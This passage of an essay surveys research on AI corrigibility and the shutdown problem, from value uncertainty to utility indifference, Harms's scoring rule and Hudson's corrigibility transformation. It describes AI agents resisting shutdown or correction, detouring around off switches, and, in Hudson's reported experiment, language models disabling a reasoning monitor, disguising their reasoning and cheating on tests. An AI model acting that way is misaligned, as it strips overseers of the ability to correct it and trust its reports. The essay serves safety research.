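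Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but argued that this doesn't help with shutdown. An AI with a perfect rule would do what people want but still wouldn't let them turn it off. If the rule were flawed, the AI would get the information it needed from people and then pursue the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the flawed case with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When the humans try to shut it down, it asks for the colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

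Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's argument by asking whether the AI would be wrong to refuse shutdown. In Arbital's example, the true human utility function isn't among the three candidates, so the AI gives it a probability of zero and no evidence can change that. But if the true function is on the list and the AI's beliefs are sound, an AI that expects shutdown to leave people worse off by their own values may well be right. Vendrov therefore attributed most of the problem to a misspecified model, meaning one with wrong built-in assumptions that the AI can't correct by learning. He didn't claim that value uncertainty would work. An AI with a broad enough list of candidates might need an impossible amount of computation, and developers might favour systems that act effectively over systems with accurate beliefs.

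Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that many people wanted corrigibility because they expected the model to be misspecified. They doubted that anyone could write a procedure that would reach the right values even with unlimited data, and they hoped that a correctable AI would remove the need for one. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility doesn't remove that need. Christiano acknowledged that uncertainty might still be useful if AI systems still have much left to learn.

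Christiano answers Taylor's question better than Vendrov does. Under Vendrov's conditions, people have little need to correct the AI. If the AI's scores in the table above are accurate, people are better off by 0.35 when it refuses correction. But if the true function isn't on its list, the 0.95 doesn't measure how people will fare, and the AI resists just as firmly.

### A single wrong sign

Carey's example shows how much harm such a fault can do. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function, making it value the −50 outcome at +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1.

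In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the total would be −0.6, so no strategy available to the human can make the expected value positive.

A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, since the faulty AI still expects to gain by continuing. The theorems about deference don't apply, because they assume the AI's beliefs about the human's values are correct given its evidence. This AI could learn exactly which case it was in and still choose the disaster.

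Carey then hard-codes the AI to obey a shutdown instruction. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one anyway. A working AI yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can detour around the point where the button works, it does, and the value returns to −2.5. Compensating the AI for shutdown, in a simple version of utility indifference, is unreliable because a trivial gain or loss from the detour determines whether the faulty AI takes it or accepts shutdown.

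In this example, a fairly rare error outweighs the benefit of all the cases in which the AI works properly. The 10% is an assumption, so the figures don't estimate how likely real systems are to fail.

Carey considers a proposal in which the AI instead checks its own model. It obeys the human for a while and tests whether the model predicts the human's instructions. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. But suppose the model represents shutting down and carrying on as the same action. Whenever the human tells the AI to shut down, it records a correct prediction. It then passes its own test, stops obeying, and carries on even when the human tells it to shut down.

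Arbital suggests that the AI would need a stranger kind of doubt, a belief that its conclusions will be worse than the humans' even after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that they want to shut it down. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Taking the warning into account doesn't help, because Death has already predicted how you will respond to it. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but Arbital leaves open whether any would give an AI a usable reason to shut down.

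## Ways to get deference without relying on value uncertainty

A commenter on Taylor's post thought that corrigible behaviour might not be very hard to get if it were the only aim. An AI could learn and respect people's instrumental preferences, meaning what they want because it leads to something else. The commenter didn't think it would be hard for an AI to learn that people would rather have an AI that accepts corrections than one that takes people apart to find out how they would have corrected it.

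Value uncertainty is a more roundabout way to get the same behaviour. The AI must learn people's terminal preferences, what they want for its own sake, and then conclude that accepting correction is the best way to satisfy them. A capable AI may conclude that it isn't, as in the example of fully updated deference. An AI that respects people's wish to be able to stop it doesn't make that calculation.

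The commenter thought the real puzzle was how to reconcile corrigibility with the common ambition of building an AI motivated only by its users' terminal preferences. That ambition makes sense because instrumental preferences can rest on mistakes, as when someone wants a medicine that doesn't work. But the commenter warned that reconciling the two might be impossible, and added that it might also be unnecessary.

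Taylor agreed that learning instrumental preferences is a good way to get corrigible behaviour. She placed them on a spectrum between terminal preferences and actions. For example, somebody presses a button (an action) to stop a machine (an instrumental preference) because they want their family to be safe (a terminal preference). She hoped to find a way of describing the world that would let an AI represent the middle of this spectrum.

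Paul Christiano had defended a similar idea earlier that month. People have some clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use. An AI could pursue these goals without settling how people should weigh their own welfare against strangers', though it would need a sound idea of what "meaningful control" is.

One difficulty is that instrumental preferences go out of date. In a later discussion of Christiano's essay, a commenter imagined an AI that had learned its user values dollars. If the dollar collapsed, the AI might sell everything else the user owned to buy more dollars. Another participant conceded that such an AI wouldn't notice the problem by default and would need new data. So the AI probably has to know something about what people ultimately want, though perhaps not enough to maximise it.

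### Taylor's three frameworks

In a follow-up post, Taylor compared three designs for a goal-directed AI:

- A value-learning sovereign infers human values and acts on them, gathering more information when that is worthwhile. If it learns the wrong terminal preferences, it may try to reshape the universe to fit them.
- A reduced-impact genie carries out a concrete task, such as producing food, while disturbing little else and deferring to people.
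- An automated philosopher helps people clarify their beliefs, and might help them develop a correct theory of how to build a safe AI.

Only the sovereign design would have to get its deference from value uncertainty. Taylor thought the first advanced AI shouldn't be a sovereign because the design is too easy to get wrong, and everyone at MIRI she had spoken to agreed. The genie's goal differs from people's own goals, so she required it to be corrigible. It might need to learn a little about human values to know what counts as a small impact, but it could look for methods that are low-impact under many possible values.

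The genie comes closest of the three to an answer, but Taylor lists corrigibility as something the genie should have without explaining how to build it in. The automated philosopher might help people work out how, though she called that idea vague.

### Deference as a preference or a goal

Christiano returned to the subject in 2017, proposing an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent's own behaviour. When the overseer presses the off switch, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers that. It doesn't have to learn anything about its plan from the switch being pressed, and it needs no compensation for shutting down. One version predicts how happy the overseer would be with each possible action. If an action works only by deceiving the overseer, the agent should predict that the overseer would object.

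This agent wants people to be able to correct it if they want to be able to. It would repair a broken switch if it predicted that its overseer would approve. Christiano also expects it to tolerate errors in its model of the human, because it can predict even with an inaccurate model that people want a robot to turn off when they press "off". An agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can also predict that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate, so it should help the overseer improve it.

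He contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves its long-term values. If those values differ slightly from the overseer's, the two can become adversaries. But he acknowledges that an agent that learns to be corrigible may fail in situations unlike its training, and that we can't rely on its corrigibility to protect against such failures.

Max Harms objected that an agent that follows human preferences might still protect its mistakes. Suppose it gives happiness too much weight. If it reveals this, people will correct it, and future people will then be worse off by its mistaken standard. It isn't clear whether the agent would act on its wish to be corrected or on that standard. In 2024, Harms therefore proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would try to give its principal, the person or group it answers to, the power to fix flaws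 in its design, thoughts and actions.

Harms illustrates part of the idea with a scoring rule for the shutdown problem:

- The agent gets 50 points if the principal exists and can give commands that reflect their preferences.
- It gets 100 points for following those commands.
- It loses 200 points for manipulating the principal, which includes disabling or killing them.

An agent that has been told to make paperclips gets 150 points for making them while leaving the principal free to give orders. If the principal tells it to stop, it gets 150 for stopping. If it kills the principal to avoid that order, it gets at most −100, however many paperclips it then makes. Because 50 of the 150 points depend on the principal being able to command it, the agent has a reason to preserve that ability as well as to permit correction.

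The rule depends on what counts as manipulation, which Harms doesn't think is easy to define. An AI that considered misleading but true statements acceptable could score 150 while steering its principal. Harms aims to specify a relationship between an agent and its principal rather than human values, and argues that this is much simpler.

Harms also expects a largely corrigible agent to help people correct its remaining flaws, and suggests training it on examples and then looking for failures in gradually less familiar settings. But training an agent to be competent may also teach it to protect itself from interference, which would make it less corrigible. Harms regards this as perhaps the best argument against the plan and doesn't know how strong the effect is. Another drawback of the design is that if the principal insisted on a bioweapon, the agent would build it after checking that they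 understood the consequences.

### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives. From most to least important, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent adds up its scores on all five, with the safety objectives weighted heavily enough that the task can't outweigh them.

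For example, suppose the agent gets 100 for waiting, −100 for acting without approval, and between −10 and 10 from the task. Ignoring the human would lose it 200 on deference and gain it at most 20 on the task. It also gets −100 for turning itself off, so it has no reason to shut down unprompted.

Nayebi can use finite penalties only because the task reward has a maximum. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which discusses how to regulate AI agents, cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale can't express an absolute ban on disobeying a shutdown command. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward.

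Nayebi's agent has an incentive to keep the switch working, since it loses points if the switch becomes less usable. But the programmers have listed the behaviours they want and attached a reward to each. Yudkowsky hoped for a single attitude that would produce such behaviours, so Nayebi's approach is closer to the specific safety measures he wanted as a first line of defence.

A wrong model of the human doesn't weaken the agent's deference, because the reward for waiting is the same however often the human makes mistakes. The self-driving car from the off-switch paper would have to let the toddler turn it off. A corrigible agent can therefore still do harm on average, as Nayebi proves. His guarantee that people don't end up worse off requires good judgment from the human, who must stop the agent whenever the available information favours doing so. It also assumes that shutting down is not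 itself harmful on average.

The agent would also have to learn what counts as truthful or irreversible. Nayebi proves that in a single decision, the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the agent's learning and planning errors. That is encouraging, but the proof uses the largest error in any situation, so the guarantee would be weak for an agent that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare case.

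### Indifference to what the AI will learn

Another commenter on Taylor's post suggested that the AI could learn from human actions while being indifferent to what it will learn. Taylor asked whether this meant subtracting from the AI's utility the value of information, which is how much better the AI expects to do by learning something before it acts. The commenter said that would work, but had been thinking of an AI that is indifferent to changes in its values, perhaps with a separate subroutine or agent collecting the information.

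Suppose an AI thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be correct. If it guesses, it scores 10 or 0, for an average of 5. It could stage a trolley problem to find out which function is correct, but this would lower its score by 1.

| | Act on a guess | Stage the trolley problem first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 5 | **9** |
| AI with the value of information (5) subtracted | **5** | 4 |

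The ordinary AI stages the trolley problem. The other AI gains nothing from learning, so it leaves the person alone, though it would still use any information it happened to receive. It has no motive to turn people into efficient morality sensors, but the commenter acknowledged that this wouldn't keep them safe. They may even be less safe in one respect, because the AI in Taylor's third case kept the human alive for their moral intuitions, and this AI has no such reason.

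Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, works out related ideas formally. In one example, an agent assigns a 50% probability to cake being what it should value and 50% to death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which to value. Suppose it knows they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

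Armstrong's remedy is to require that the agent's current beliefs about values match, on average, what it expects to believe later, whatever it does and whatever facts it takes as given. An agent that knows it would be told "cake" must already believe that cake is good, so it gains nothing by not asking. This would stop the agent from steering the answer, but it might still stage trolley problems to get information that would improve its decisions. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

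He offers a more direct design as well, which extends utility indifference from shutdown to changes of goal. When the programmers replace utility function *u* with *v*, the agent's new utility becomes:

v − E[v | the change happens] + E[u | the change does not happen]

Suppose the agent expects 8 from continuing with *u* and 3 from switching to *v*. If it switches, it gets a correction of 5, so it expects 8 either way. If it could persuade the programmers to give it an easy goal worth 100, the correction would be −92 and it would still expect 8. It therefore has no reason to prevent the change or to influence which goal it gets.

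Like an agent indifferent to shutdown, this one permits correction but doesn't want it. But it accepts a new goal even if its model of the human is wrong, because it doesn't have to believe that the new goal is better. This is an advantage over value uncertainty, as long as the programmers notice the mistake and the channel for making changes still works.

The agent also plans as though its goal will never change. *resource gathering and precorriged agents*, a post that the commenter recommended to Taylor, describes how somebody could exploit this by asking the agent for £1,000,000 and promising to return triple tomorrow if it still has the same goal. The agent accepts, even though everyone knows that its goal will change overnight. The post suggests making the agent also value resources that would be useful for goals it might have later. This makes the agent harder to cheat, but also gives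 it a reason to accumulate power.

### Rewarding the AI as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify almost any goal so that an AI accepts changes to that goal. The designers first let the AI refuse changes without penalty. They then score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the AI refused all changes, and add a small bonus for accepting them.

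In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that disables these requests. The numbers used here, a 50% chance of a request and a bonus of 0.1, are illustrative.

| The agent's choice | Original score | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
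| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | **10.1** |
| Take the detour and refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Take the detour and accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

With the original scores, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour, because 8 is better than 5. After the transformation, it goes directly and accepts. It considers only the score for its current choice and receives that score before carrying out the choice, so later changes to its goal can't affect it.

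Hudson's agent needs no model of human values, so errors in such a model can't make it resist correction. But its score is the same whether or not people are able to correct it, so it wouldn't sacrifice any of that score to repair a broken correction channel. Hudson says designers must ensure that disrupting the channel lowers the agent's score at least slightly, because the transformation doesn't discourage disruption that leaves the score unchanged. An agent with a bad goal could also do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

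Hudson also tested the idea on language models. Developers usually train out the main problems before releasing a model and fix rarer ones later, which works only while models accept changes or can't resist them. Hudson gave three models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat.

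When prompted to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When given the transformed goal instead, they did so 1% of the time, and their attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. Although they became much more willing to be stopped, they cheated no less often, doing so in 92% of cases.

Hudson changed only the prompt, so the result may partly reflect how well the language models follow instructions. He expects training on the transformed goal to make the behaviour more robust, but he tested this only on small agents in grid worlds. The experiment also doesn't test Taylor's models, because he didn't give the language models a probability distribution over human utility functions or make their deference depend on one.
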